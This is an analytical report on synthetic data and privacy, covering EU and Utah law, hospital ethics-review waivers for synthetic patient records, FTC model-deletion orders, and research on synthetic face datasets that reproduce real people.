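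A useful file will nearly always reveal a little about somebody, and the EDPB allows for this by asking for an insignificant likelihood rather than zero. To lower that likelihood, the shop could record ages over 75 as a single group, merge small towns, or leave Marta out of the training data. Each change would make the data somewhat less accurate about elderly people in small places.

### Permission to synthesise

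Even a perfectly anonymous file is made from personal data, so the EDPB treats anonymisation as a use of that data that needs its own legal basis, such as consent or the company's legitimate interests. If the records include special categories of data, such as health information, the company also needs one of the GDPR's exemptions for those categories.

A company can usually rely on its existing legal basis if anonymisation is part of the same activity and serves the same purposes. If the bookshop uses purchase histories to recommend books and generates synthetic customers to test the recommendations, its existing basis probably covers this. Selling synthetic customers to a research firm is a different purpose, so the shop would have to justify it separately.

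The EDPB expects companies to tell customers clearly that their personal data will be used to produce anonymous data, which then falls outside the GDPR. Companies should not call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable. They should also document the process, including their tests, and keep the records. Outsiders have no obvious way to see these records, but a regulator can use them to check a company's claim that its data is anonymous.

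These rules protect consent better than any privacy test could, because they apply before the shop turns the customer's information into an anonymous file. After that, the GDPR no longer limits the file's use, so if Marta objects to helping a research firm, she has to say so beforehand.

In Opinion 28/2024, on AI models, the EDPB (2024) suggests a simple form of synthesis to reduce the use of personal data. Developers would replace real names and email addresses in training data with fake ones, especially where the actual content matters little, as in training language models. A developer can cite this as a safeguard when arguing that its legitimate interests outweigh those of the people in the data. The 2026 draft similarly favours companies that anonymise data immediately and delete the originals. A company using either measure must still obtain real records first. Fake names alone would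 not make the bookshop's records anonymous, since Marta's age, town and reading would still point to her.

### When the original use was unlawful

If the shop had no legal basis for fitting the generator, its problem is equivalent to one that Opinion 28/2024 deals with, where a developer unlawfully trained an AI model on personal data.

It sets a demanding standard for calling a model anonymous. A regulator should see enough evidence that nobody using reasonable means could extract personal data about the people in the training set, and that the model's output does not relate to them. A model can fail this test even if its developer never intended it to reveal information about those people, because its parameters may retain that information. A generator could fail even if a single file it produced was anonymous.

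If an unlawfully trained model still contains personal data, the original breach can make later use unlawful too, whether by the developer or another company. According to Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection*, a company that uses someone else's model may face sanctions if it fails to assess how the developer built it.

A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* explains, however, that the earlier breach should not affect the lawfulness of later use if someone anonymises the model first and the later use involves no personal data. If the company feeds new customers' details into the model, the GDPR applies to those details.

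The opinion concerns models, but the same reasoning seems to apply to synthetic files. If the bookshop's file is truly anonymous, the research firm can use it freely even though the shop broke the law to make it, but the shop would still be liable. In slides, the EDPB secretariat (2025) stressed that regulators can always act on what happened during development. They can fine the shop or order it to erase the data it used unlawfully.

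The 2026 draft makes this result look stranger. If anonymisation needs a legal basis, a shop that had none for its original use of the data cannot rely on that use to justify anonymising it. The shop may therefore break the law a second time by making the file anonymous, even though doing so takes the file outside the GDPR. The two documents are still compatible, because making the file and using it are separate acts, and the GDPR covers only the first.

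There is a good case for calling this discharge. The GDPR protects people from misuse of information about them, and the research firm has no such information. A rule that treated anonymous data as permanently tainted by its source would be almost impossible to apply, since later users often could not find out where a pattern came from. It would restrict those users without making the people in the source data any safer. The shop would still be punished, and the EDPB's standard for anonymity is high enough that few companies could use this route by accident.

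But Marta's objection to helping the research firm holds even if no one can identify her. The shop has sold something it could make only by using her records unlawfully, and it may still profit if the fine is smaller than the sale price. The buyer of an anonymous file also has less reason to be careful, because it doesn't have to ask how the developer trained the model, as it would if it received a model containing personal data.

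In this report's terms, the rule discharges the duty of confidentiality but only partly launders the limits on use, because the shop can still be held responsible for what it did to the source. How much that helps depends on whether a regulator finds out, and Marta cannot tell from a truly anonymous file that her records went into it.

### The EU rules are still changing

The 2026 guidelines are a consultation draft. The EDPB invited comments until 30 October 2026, and the final version may differ.

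The definition of personal data has also been in dispute. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would have added a test to the GDPR under which the same information could be personal data for one organisation but not for another, depending on what each could do with it. The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in a joint opinion in February 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

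The member states sided with the regulators. The negotiating position they agreed on 21 October 2026, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the current definition. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), it also adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable. Negotiations with the European Parliament cannot start until it has agreed its own position.

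Keeping the existing definition of personal data does not undo *EDPS v SRB*, because the court reached its relative reading under existing law. It does leave more of the detail to regulators. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objects to this, arguing that the same regulators have already turned the GDPR into a "law of everything".

An exception in the package that the member states support could matter more to makers of synthetic data. It would let companies use sensitive personal data when developing AI systems, with added safeguards. If it becomes law, a company might find it easier to justify fitting a generator to health records. The people in those records would then have less say over the fitting, which is the only stage where the GDPR still gives them any.

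### Utah's synthetic data clause

Suppose Marta's mountain town is in Utah and the Utah Consumer Privacy Act covers the bookshop. The state amended this act in 2024 through a bill, SB 149, which took effect on 1 May.

Under the act, personal data is information that is linked, or reasonably linkable, to an identified or identifiable individual. It does not include de-identified data. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024) sets out what ordinary de-identified data requires:

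1. Nobody can reasonably link the data to an identified or identifiable individual.
2. The company that holds it takes reasonable measures to ensure that nobody can associate it with an individual.
3. The company publicly commits to keep and use it only in de-identified form and not to try to re-identify it.
4. The company's contracts require anyone who receives the data to follow the second and third conditions.

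SB 149 then adds, in a separate sentence, that "deidentified data" includes synthetic data. It defines synthetic data as data "generated by computer algorithms or statistical models" that does not contain personal data.

The most natural reading is that synthetic data need not meet the four conditions, because the sentence stands apart from them. Lawyers have read it broadly. Orrick's *Utah AI Laws Require Consumer-Facing Disclosures Starting May 1* (2024) tells businesses simply that synthetic data is not personal data. Akin Gump's *Utah updates consumer privacy and protection acts with AI focused provisions* describes a specific exclusion that lets companies broadly use data the act did not previously exclude. A court could instead decide that synthetic data is only an example of de-identified data and must meet the same conditions, so a cautious company would meet them anyway.

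The definition is also circular, because it excludes synthetic data from personal data but counts data as synthetic only if it contains no personal data. The circularity can be resolved by asking whether the information is reasonably linkable to someone. If the three Parkinson's readers in the file are reasonably linkable to Marta, the file contains personal data and the exclusion does not apply. On this strict reading, SB 149 changed very little, because data that nobody could link to a person was never personal data.

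A looser reading gives the clause more effect. The file has no row for Marta, so it arguably does not "contain" her data, even though her neighbour can learn about her from it. This reading fits Akin Gump's view that the bill excluded something new, but it would make the exclusion depend on the data's form rather than on what it reveals. The strict reading seems better because the act defines personal data by whether someone can link it to a person. Even under the strict reading, Marta would have a weaker case than in Europe. Under the Utah act, a person is identifiable only if others can "readily" identify them, and the act has no equivalent of the EDPB's comparison for showing that an inference depends on her.

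If the exclusion applies, the shop's deal with the research firm would not count as a sale, because Utah defines a sale as an exchange of personal data for money. A synthetic customer's apparent illness would also not count as sensitive data, which is a type of personal data. The act still covers the shop's work on the real records, because it counts use and analysis of personal data as processing.

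For ordinary de-identified data, Utah relies heavily on companies' public and contractual promises, whereas the EDPB gives contracts only a supporting role. Utah's synthetic data clause, on its natural reading, requires no promises. A shop that relies on that clause may therefore never have publicly committed not to re-identify anyone, a commitment its customers could look for if it used ordinary de-identification.

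## Hospitals that waive ethics review for research on synthetic patients

Medical researchers usually have to satisfy an ethics committee as well as privacy law. Before they study patients or their records, the committee decides whether the study is worth doing, what risks it carries and whether the patients must consent. The committee is called an institutional review board, or IRB, in the United States and a research ethics board in Canada. In September 2025 *Nature* reported that medical institutions in Canada, Italy and the United States were letting researchers use synthetic patient data without the usual review.

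### The waivers in St. Louis and Ottawa

Washington University School of Medicine in St. Louis (WashU) uses software from the Israeli company MDClone to make synthetic patients from its electronic health records. By June 2021 it was offering them widely to its researchers, according to *Synthetic data mimics real health-care data without patient-privacy concerns* (Strait, 2021), an article from the school's news office. Philip Payne, who directed its informatics institute, gave the legal reasoning in InformationWeek's *How Synthetic Data Accelerates Coronavirus Research*: "this is no longer potentially identifiable human subjects' data". According to WashU's documentation for the software, using the data is not human subject research. Healthcare Innovation's *Washington University Informatics Researchers Describe Value of Synthetic Data* reports that WashU researchers therefore don't need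 IRB approval for each new study.

This reasoning follows the Common Rule, the US federal policy on research with human participants. *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), a World Health Organization report on ethics oversight, explains that when researchers work only with existing data, the rule limits review to "identifiable private information".

The Ottawa Hospital uses the same software, and a November 2021 press release on Business Wire credited the software with "shortened timelines and approval processes". CHEO, the city's children's hospital, launched its own synthetic data platform in January 2023 (CHEO Research Institute, *New synthetic data platform launches; seeking collaborators*, 2023). Canada's national research ethics policy exempts studies from ethics review if they rely only on existing anonymous information and do not generate identifiable information.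 It defines anonymous information as data that "never had identifiers associated with it", according to the Panel on Research Ethics' *Is Research Ethics Board (REB) review required?*.

Synthetic data fits that definition awkwardly. CHEO's *Research Ethics Guidance* (2025) gives an anonymous survey as its example and treats anonymised information, whose identifiers have been permanently removed, as a separate category. The exemption mentions only anonymous information. An invented patient never had a name or a health card number, so each row looks anonymous. But the generator was trained on records that had both, and in that respect the file is closer to anonymised data. A hospital that skips review has to judge the file by its rows rather than its origin. That reading is defensible, though people who fill in an anonymous survey have at least chosen to answer it.

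### Who reviews the use of the real records

A waiver of ethics review for synthetic data does not necessarily cover the real records used to generate it. In Ontario, researchers need an ethics board's approval to obtain identifiable health records without patients' consent. According to CHEO, the board must find, among other things, that the research is impossible without the records and that the public interest outweighs the intrusion on privacy.

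A hospital that synthesises its own records may not need ethics approval. Pilgram, Ko and colleagues (2025) write in *Protecting patient privacy in tabular synthetic health data* that Ontario's health privacy law would permit synthesis without consent. They defend synthetic data against the charge that it is a legal loophole, and one of them, Khaled El Emam, created CHEO's platform. They say that fitting the generator still needs a lawful basis, as it does under EU law, even if that basis isn't consent. But an organisation can meet this privacy requirement without an ethics committee reviewing the project.

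At WashU, researchers write a query and download a synthetic file within minutes or hours, so a committee is unlikely to examine each synthesis. If a committee reviews the use of the real records at all, it must do so when the school sets up or changes the platform, before anyone knows what the individual studies will be.

Research has escaped review before because two organisations each did part of it. WHO describes a study of "emotional contagion" in which Facebook manipulated users' news feeds to see how their moods changed. Cornell University, whose researchers worked on the results, decided that it had nothing to review because Facebook had already run the experiment. Research on synthetic patients can escape review in a similar way if a hospital treats the synthesis as an internal use of its records and the later study as research without human subjects. The comparison is imperfect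 because nobody manipulates patients to make synthetic data.

Other countries have different rules on ethics review. According to WHO, the Indian Council of Medical Research requires it for the secondary use of medical records, but Switzerland and the European Union do not require it for research on anonymised data. In South Korea, synthesising health records for research may need a board's approval, according to Pilgram, Ko and colleagues. The Italian case is also subject to the EU's test for anonymous data, which a synthetic file can fail.

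### Changes since the *Nature* report

In its July 2026 report, WHO advises researchers to use synthetic data only to strengthen privacy, "and not as a means of escaping oversight". It suggests that ethics committees or other bodies may have to oversee such research, and wants researchers to disclose where the data came from and what privacy risks remain. Hospitals are not required to follow this advice.

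Shortly before the *Nature* report, on 2 September, the University of Washington (2025), which is in Seattle and has no connection with WashU, began to require IRB review for some AI research on patient records even if the records have been de-identified. The rule applies to studies led by its medical school, using its own patients' data, if re-identification could cause significant harm. It's unclear whether the rule would cover synthetic data.

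CHEO's revised guidance of December 2025 includes the exemption for anonymous information. Canadian Healthcare Technology (February 2026) quoted an expert who said synthetic data was still rarely used across Canada. Canadian hospitals could therefore still settle the rules before the practice becomes routine.

### The case for skipping review

Ethics committees exist largely to protect people whom researchers recruit, treat or identify, and a study of synthetic patients involves no such people. Review also takes time, and delay can harm patients. Randi Foraker, a WashU researcher, said in the 2021 article that synthetic data could reduce months of work to a single day. In MDClone's *Q&A with Dr. Johnathan Mack*, a clinician estimated that one project took four to six weeks instead of at least four to six months, partly because he could explore his question without applying to an ethics board.

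These estimates come from a university promoting its platform and a company selling one, but researchers do struggle to get individual-level data. Pilgram, Ko and colleagues cite five reviews of attempts to obtain such data from researchers who ran earlier studies, with success rates from zero to 58%. Susser, Schiff and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Health Data*, add that synthetic records might fill gaps in data on rare conditions and small groups of patients, who may otherwise get worse diagnostic tools.

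WashU also requires its researchers to complete training and sign an agreement to use the data only for scientific research, so a contract still limits how they use it even though no committee checks each study. The synthetic files seem accurate enough for early work. WashU's team repeated three analyses, on sepsis, chlamydia and deaths among injured children, and reached the same conclusions with synthetic data as with real data. Foraker cautioned that this would not hold in every case, and suggested using synthetic data for preliminary results before requesting the real records.

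The claim of no privacy risk is weaker. The 2021 article states that nobody can tie the synthetic data back to real people, but nobody can safely promise that, given the attacks on synthetic tables that had passed the usual checks. The risk is probably small when trained staff explore a file under contract, and larger when a hospital shares it widely.

### What anonymity leaves out

WashU's chlamydia analysis mapped infection rates by ZIP code. Such a map doesn't have to identify any patient, and a health department might publish one for good reasons. But it could stigmatise everyone in a neighbourhood, including people who have never been to the hospital.

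Ethics guidelines already recognise this kind of interest. The guidelines of CIOMS, an international council of medical science organisations, let a committee waive consent for research that reuses old records on three conditions. The research must be impracticable without the waiver, have important social value, and pose no more than minimal risk to the participants "or to the group" they belong to. If a hospital exempts synthetic data from review, patients' records can be used without either their consent or a committee's judgement that these conditions are met.

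Some uses are also far removed from the care that produced the records. In 2022 the McGill University Health Centre (MUHC) in Montreal announced that McGill researchers could apply to use synthetic data based on more than three million patients at Sheba Medical Centre in Israel. Many of those patients might be glad to help, but it is less likely that they expected to. *Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS* notes more generally that people whose records train a generator may never have agreed to synthesis, commercial use or sharing across borders.

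Commercial use is the most contentious. CHEO says on its synthetic data page that companies as well as researchers can use the data to train and test their models and software. Pilgram, Ko and colleagues think that using public health data to generate synthetic customers for marketing might be lawful in Britain, but could fall short of the regulator's advice to use anonymous information only in ways people would reasonably expect. They also describe an Ontario case in which a medical software company de-identified patients' records and sold them. The privacy commissioner criticised the company's lack of transparency but found no evidence of poor anonymisation or unlawful use.

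Surveys have found persistent distrust of drug and insurance companies, though some patients see benefits in private research. WHO says that researchers must avoid sharing data for commercial reuse without informed consent, even if it is anonymised. That rule may be too strict for a company testing whether its appointment software works, but it is easier to defend when a company is building a product that the patients would have refused to help with.

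### The Havasupai dispute and collective interests

In the early 1990s, researchers from Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai, a tribe from the Grand Canyon. The donors understood that the research was about diabetes, which was common in the tribe. Researchers later also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. Members sued, and in 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 of them and return the remaining blood.

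The consent form referred broadly to behavioural and medical disorders, so the researchers could argue that it covered some of the later work. But the donors had consented based on what they believed the project was for. Removing their names would not have resolved their objection, because the findings about inbreeding and migration concerned the whole tribe.

A synthetic version of the Havasupai data could have supported similar findings if the generator preserved the relevant patterns, and the university could not have meaningfully returned it. Hospital research differs from the Havasupai case because patients mostly give information to get treated, whereas the Havasupai gave blood for a particular project. A table of blood pressures also reveals much less about a people's origins than DNA does. But a hospital file that records ethnicity or home community can still support claims about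 addiction, mental illness or sexual health in a small group.

The claims may also be false. WHO warns of "intersectional hallucinations", in which a generator produces associations between characteristics such as age, race and gender that do not exist in the source data. Researchers could therefore report a damaging finding about a small community that is an artefact of the generator, and no committee would have asked them to check it against real data.

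The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, state what a community may be owed in such cases. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Authority to control matters most here because it gives the community a say over data about its members, including data that does not identify any of them.

Canada's national policy requires researchers to engage First Nations, Inuit and Métis communities before the secondary use of data that originates from them. The Panel on Research Ethics sets out this duty alongside the exemption for anonymous information, so a hospital that exempts synthetic data from review should not assume that it has also exempted researchers from engaging these communities. It is debatable whether synthetic data still "originates" from a community. The better answer seems to be yes, at least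 when the data can be used to study the community, because that is when its members could be harmed.

### Following one withdrawal

Suppose Lena, who has diabetes, agrees that her hospital may use her records for research. The hospital fits a generator to her records and thousands of others, then gives a synthetic file to a university, which uses it to train a model that predicts which patients will benefit from a drug. The University of Waterloo's *Setting standards and unlocking the potential of synthetic data in health research* describes a real project similar to this last step, in which researchers used synthetic data from The Ottawa Hospital to train a model of a drug's efficacy for individual patients. After the university has trained its model, Lena changes her mind about letting the hospital use her records for research.

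The hospital still needs Lena's medical record to treat her, but it can delete her data from the copy it keeps for research. The rules support this step best. CIOMS tells researchers not to use the online data of people who refuse, and under the GDPR someone who withdraws consent can stop any further use that depended on it, though earlier use remains lawful. But the hospital may never have relied on consent. Pilgram, Ko and colleagues note that British research organisations typically rely on other legal grounds, such as a public task. If the hospital did the same, Lena has no consent to withdraw, though she may have a right to object.

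The next step would be to retrain the generator without Lena's data. In Europe she may be able to demand erasure if the generator still contains personal data about her, but not if it is anonymous. Regulators have ordered companies to delete models trained on data they had no right to use, but Lena's hospital had her permission at the time. Research guidance is vaguer. In discussing data from private online groups, WHO says participants should know that they can withdraw it "to the extent possible", which leaves the hospital to decide what is possible.

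If a platform builds each synthetic file afresh from current records, Lena drops out of the next one automatically. A hospital with a large neural generator would have to retrain it, perhaps every time someone withdrew, which may be expensive. Retraining can also put Lena's privacy at risk. If the hospital releases one file made with her record and another made without it, anyone who knows when she withdrew can compare them and look for what changed. It would be safer to remove withdrawn patients in batches, or to train the generator with differential privacy and track the total privacy budget.

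The hospital would then have to recall the file it gave the university. WHO describes a similar case in New Zealand. With approval from a university ethics committee, a researcher de-identified a set of chest X-rays and made it available to researchers worldwide under a data agreement. Later research on this and other collections showed that individual X-rays could be linked, so someone who held identifiable images of the same patients could have re-identified them. Requests were therefore made to remove the collection from its hosting platforms and to stop sharing the original. These steps can prevent new downloads, but they do not by themselves erase copies that researchers already have.

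Those X-rays belonged to particular patients, but none of the synthetic rows is Lena's, so the university would have to discard the whole file. It may be impossible to tell which files her record influenced. *Synthetic artificial intelligence in cardiology* notes that synthetic data often lacks an audit trail linking its output to the training records. Unless the file is still personal data, the university's duty to return or delete it probably depends on its contract with the hospital.

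Retraining the drug model is the least likely step. The university may not know that Lena withdrew, and ordinary research rules do not clearly require it to act even if it does. There is also a reasonable argument against requiring it to retrain, because one patient among thousands barely changes the model and taking a useful tool out of use could harm other people with diabetes. That argument is strong for one person but weaker if a whole community withdraws, because the community's records may have changed the model a good deal and it may object to the model's purpose.

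A hospital that cannot reverse synthesis should at least tell patients so when it asks for consent, and let them refuse synthesis while still agreeing to other research.

### Broad consent, opt-outs and committees

Under broad consent, patients agree once to unspecified future research. CIOMS accepts this for newly collected data, and broad consent would give a hospital better grounds for synthesis than silence does. But patients learn less from broader wording, as the Havasupai case shows. WHO doubts that broad consent is enough for unforeseeable data sharing, and adds that asking for consent may be meaningless if patients fear losing care by refusing. It also reports disagreement over whether synthesis needs consent. Some argue that the output is anonymous, while others point out that the generator may have learned from identifiable records.

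An opt-out takes less effort from patients and keeps more of them in the data. CIOMS says an opt-out counts only if people know about it, have enough information, are told they can withdraw their data and have a genuine chance to object. The Ottawa Hospital's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* partly meets the first two conditions but does not describe a way to refuse. It names MDClone, says synthetic data can be used for research and describes it as "made-up data about made-up people". That phrase is accurate about the rows, but a patient could easily miss that the made-up people come from real records, even though the next sentence says so.

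Letting patients opt out of having their records used to generate synthetic data seems feasible. Since February 2025, CHEO has automatically included its patients in a programme that lets research teams contact families about studies, unless they withdraw. A hospital could run a similar opt-out for synthetic data. But if people from one group opt out more often than others, the synthetic data will represent that group less well. Someone who opts out can also still be affected by a finding about her neighbourhood or tribe, because other members' records will support it.

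Only a committee can consider interests that no individual can protect alone. But an ordinary ethics committee may be the wrong one, since WHO finds that these committees often examine research too early and lack expertise in AI, and that some could not judge whether people in a data set were at risk of re-identification. South Korea's guide to synthetic data suggests a panel of at least three experts to decide whether the synthesis was sound and the result no longer personal. Such a panel could detect a generator that leaks personal data, but nobody would ask it whether patients would object to the data's buyer.

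A data access committee, which decides who may use a collection and on what terms, could fill that gap. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR), Canada's main public funder of medical research, gave similar advice for databases intended for unspecified future studies. It recommended review by an ethics board within a defined framework and, where appropriate, an advisory committee that included people affected by the condition under study (CIHR, 2005).

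For synthetic data, this would mean reviewing the generator once, before the hospital fits it to real records, and specifying its permitted uses. Researchers exploring ordinary medical questions could then download files the same day, as they do at WashU. Companies, and anyone studying a small or Indigenous community, would need separate approval. This would preserve most of the time saved. It also fits the "proportionate governance" that *What Are the Useful Characteristics of Synthetic Data?* (Oliver, 2026) recommends after interviews with 19 researchers who had used secure administrative or health data. The committee would still depend on researchers to describe their purposes truthfully, so the hospital would have to write the permitted uses into its agreements and occasionally check how people used the files.

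## Synthetic faces and orders to delete models trained without consent

Many face-recognition systems were trained on photographs of people who never dealt with whoever collected them. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025), a review of 25 synthetic face datasets, reports that the makers of CASIA-WebFace, a popular collection of real faces, took 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people from the film website IMDb without their consent. Developers can now train a recogniser on artificial faces instead, but they usually need a collection like CASIA-WebFace to make those faces.

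### From scraped photographs to a recogniser

A face recogniser turns each photograph into an embedding, and two pictures of the same person should produce similar embeddings. Training it requires many pictures of each of several thousand people. CemiFace, a synthetic dataset from 2024, contains 55 pictures of each of about 10,000 supposedly invented people.

Several of the same researchers later traced the sources of such datasets in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2026). They report that CemiFace's makers trained their generator on CASIA-WebFace and controlled whose face it drew with embeddings from an existing recogniser. That recogniser had been trained on about four million celebrity photographs from WebFace4M, another scraped collection, so photographs collected without consent entered the process twice. A recogniser trained on CemiFace averages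 92.3% accuracy on five standard tests, compared with 94.7% for one trained on a similar number of real photographs from CASIA-WebFace.

*Real Risks of Fake Data* (Whitney and Norman, 2024) argues that developers can use synthetic faces to get around consent, and that this weakens the main federal protection Americans have. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mostly on its power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. It can act against a company that misleads people, even unintentionally, about how it uses their data. But to remove what the company gained, the FTC must also connect the data to a product. This is difficult when a company keeps poor records, and harder when it has mixed real, altered and generated images over several rounds of training. The FTC must also largely trust the company's word that it has deleted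 everything.

Whitney and Norman's main example is the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face-recognition system wrongly flagged customers as likely criminals. Rite Aid had trained the system on footage from its shops without customers' consent. The FTC treated Rite Aid's use of the system as unfair, but Whitney and Norman think it could have acted earlier, over the collection of the footage. If Rite Aid had trained the system on synthetic faces, the FTC would have had to wait for evidence of harm.

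This argument is strongest when a company misuses its own customers' photographs. Whoever scraped IMDb had made no promise to the actors pictured there, so the FTC might have struggled to show deception even if nobody had generated synthetic faces.

### What Everalbum had to delete

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC (2021) alleged, among other things, that the company had promised to delete the photos of users who deactivated their accounts but kept them indefinitely. The settlement required Everalbum to delete models it had built from users' photos. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote in a statement quoted by the World Privacy Forum that Everalbum would have to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". JOLT Digest notes that in earlier cases Google had paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion, but both had kept their algorithms.

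The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. Within 90 days, it also had to delete face embeddings made without users' express consent and any "Affected Work Product", meaning models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part using" biometric information it collected from Ever's users. The company had to confirm each deletion in a sworn statement.

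The order does not mention synthetic data. Suppose Everalbum had trained a face generator on its users' photos, used it to produce a million synthetic faces, and trained a recogniser on those faces alone.

The order would clearly cover the generator. It is a model, Everalbum would have developed it using the photos, and the definition is not limited to models that recognise faces.

The order probably would not require deleting the synthetic faces, because they are images and not models or algorithms. Its rule on deleting photos covers only those collected from users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. The FTC's best argument might be that the order defines a face embedding as data "derived in whole or in part from an image of an individual's face", which, read literally, could include a synthetic face. But the order's only example is a list of numbers, and a court might well decide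 that a picture is not an embedding.

The recogniser is the hardest to classify. Everalbum could argue that it trained the recogniser without anyone's biometric information, which the order defines as data about an "identified or identifiable person". An FTC letter summarising the order describes the affected models as developed using images from users' photos, which most naturally means trained on the photos directly. The FTC could reply that Everalbum needed those photos to make the synthetic faces, and so developed the recogniser "in part" with them.

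The FTC's reading seems better, because a company that kept the recogniser would keep much of what it had gained from the photos. It also fits the definition in *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023), a paper on ways to carry out such remedies. That definition calls for removing the effects of improperly used data from any component of a model. But the FTC's reading sets no obvious limit on which models an order covers. If someone used the recogniser to filter pictures for another model, the order would arguably cover that model too.

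The order's rules for future conduct leave a bigger gap. Everalbum must get users' express consent before using their biometric information to create face embeddings or train a face-recognition model, but the order does not mention training a face generator. The order does apply to anyone acting "directly or indirectly", so the FTC could argue that a company which trains a generator in order to train a recogniser is indirectly using the biometric information to train the recogniser. A company that only wanted to sell the synthetic faces would have a stronger defence.

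The buyers would have an even stronger defence, because the order binds only Everalbum, its successors, and people who knowingly act together with it. An unrelated company that bought the faces and trained its own recogniser would not have to delete it. It is also unclear how much a deletion order would help once a model is public. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) points out that nobody knows how the FTC would treat a company that had openly released a model before being told to delete it.

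Whitney and Norman, writing in 2024, list later cases in which the FTC required model deletion, including those against Rite Aid, Amazon's Ring and the weight-loss app Kurbo. All ended in settlements, so no court had yet decided how far the FTC could take this remedy.

### The 2026 OkCupid settlement

In March 2026 the FTC settled a case that seemed well suited to a deletion order. The FTC alleged that in 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million of its users' photos, along with location and other information, to Clarifai, a face-recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow this, and OkCupid placed no contractual limits on Clarifai's use of the data.

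The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas from misrepresenting how they handle personal information. It does not require anyone to delete photos or models, and it does not bind Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing. The law firm Venable, in *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026), notes that this was the first privacy case of its kind under FTC chair Andrew Ferguson and that the order is lighter than many earlier ones.

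Clarifai deleted the photos anyway. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026), it certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April, and later told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos and had not shared the data. This is good for the users, but it came about twelve years after the transfer, and Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models. Nobody outside the company knows whether other models derived from those models still exist.

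The case suggests that whether a model is deleted depends heavily on what the FTC chooses to ask for. If a company in Clarifai's position had used the photos to make and sell synthetic faces, the buyers would have kept the faces even after the company deleted the photos and every model trained on them.

### Matching synthetic faces to real people

Whether synthetic faces reproduce real people matters to those people and could change how an order like Everalbum's applies. If a synthetic face is recognisably a particular user, it arguably depicts an identifiable person, and a company that trains on it would find it harder to deny using biometric information.

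Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024), in *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, looked for such faces in six synthetic datasets. They used a recogniser to compare every synthetic image with every photograph in the generator's training set, then sorted the pairs by similarity and examined the top 1,500 for each dataset. They ignored pictures of children, who are hard for both recognisers and people to tell apart, images with no face, and pairs that did not convince a human observer. They published only examples that several observers unanimously accepted.

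Researchers found real people in all six datasets. Some synthetic images were close copies of a photograph, while others showed the same person in a different pose or light. The researchers easily found matches among the top 100 pairs in DCFace, although its makers had tried to prevent this by removing images too similar to the training photographs.

Human judgement was necessary because the recogniser matched almost every synthetic image to someone. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel warned against treating these matches as proof. Borsukiewicz and colleagues repeated this kind of test in a 2026 study, using five recognisers on nine synthetic datasets, and their results support the warning. They set each recogniser to a false match rate of 0.1%, meaning that it should wrongly match one in 1,000 pairs of different people. At that rate, comparing a single synthetic face with all 494,414 photographs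 in CASIA-WebFace would produce about 494 false matches. Nearly every synthetic face matched someone in that collection, including faces from generators that had not been trained on it, which the researchers call "phantom leakage". The results also varied widely between recognisers. For one pair of datasets, one recogniser matched 0.3% of the synthetic faces and another matched 97.4%.

The study's own measure, Scaled Overlap, compares synthetic faces with a baseline of real people, who also resemble one another. It can be written as

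Scaled Overlap = 100 × P(s > r)

Here s is the similarity between a randomly chosen synthetic person and the closest real one, and r is the similarity between a randomly chosen real person and the closest other real person. A score of 50 means that synthetic people are no closer to real people than real people are to each other. To compare people instead of single pictures, the researchers averaged the embeddings of all of each person's pictures.

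CemiFace scored 93.3 against WebFace4M. SFace2 (68.5) and IDNet (57.1) also scored above 50, both against CASIA-WebFace, the source of their generators' training data. No dataset scored above 50 against a collection its makers had not used, so the phantom matches had disappeared.

CemiFace got its score partly because five of the 55 pictures of each supposedly invented person were copies of a real photograph, which its makers had included to keep the person's appearance consistent. Without the copies, the score was still about 89, so the generated pictures also stayed very close to real people. The photographs came from WebFace4M, which was used to train the recogniser that guided the generator. They were not in the generator's own training data, so a company that checked only that data would have missed the worst of the problem.

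A score below 50 does not prove that a dataset contains no real people. DCFace scored 43.4 against CASIA-WebFace, yet Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel had found real people in DCFace. An overall score can miss a few badly exposed people, as it can with outliers in tables, and the researchers still recommend comparing individual pictures to find them.

### Tracing a recogniser back to its source

These tests require both the synthetic faces and the real photographs behind them, but a regulator or a worried user may have access only to the finished recogniser. In *Have I Seen You?*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) tried to infer a recogniser's training data from the recogniser alone. They trained eleven recognisers, each on a different synthetic dataset, and tested each on faces from all eleven datasets and from seven datasets of real faces.

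Their method relies on recognisers learning to separate the people in their training data especially well. For each dataset, the researchers averaged the embeddings of 500 people and measured how similar the embeddings of another 500 were to that average. An unusually low similarity suggested that the recogniser had trained on that dataset. The method identified the right synthetic dataset all eleven times.

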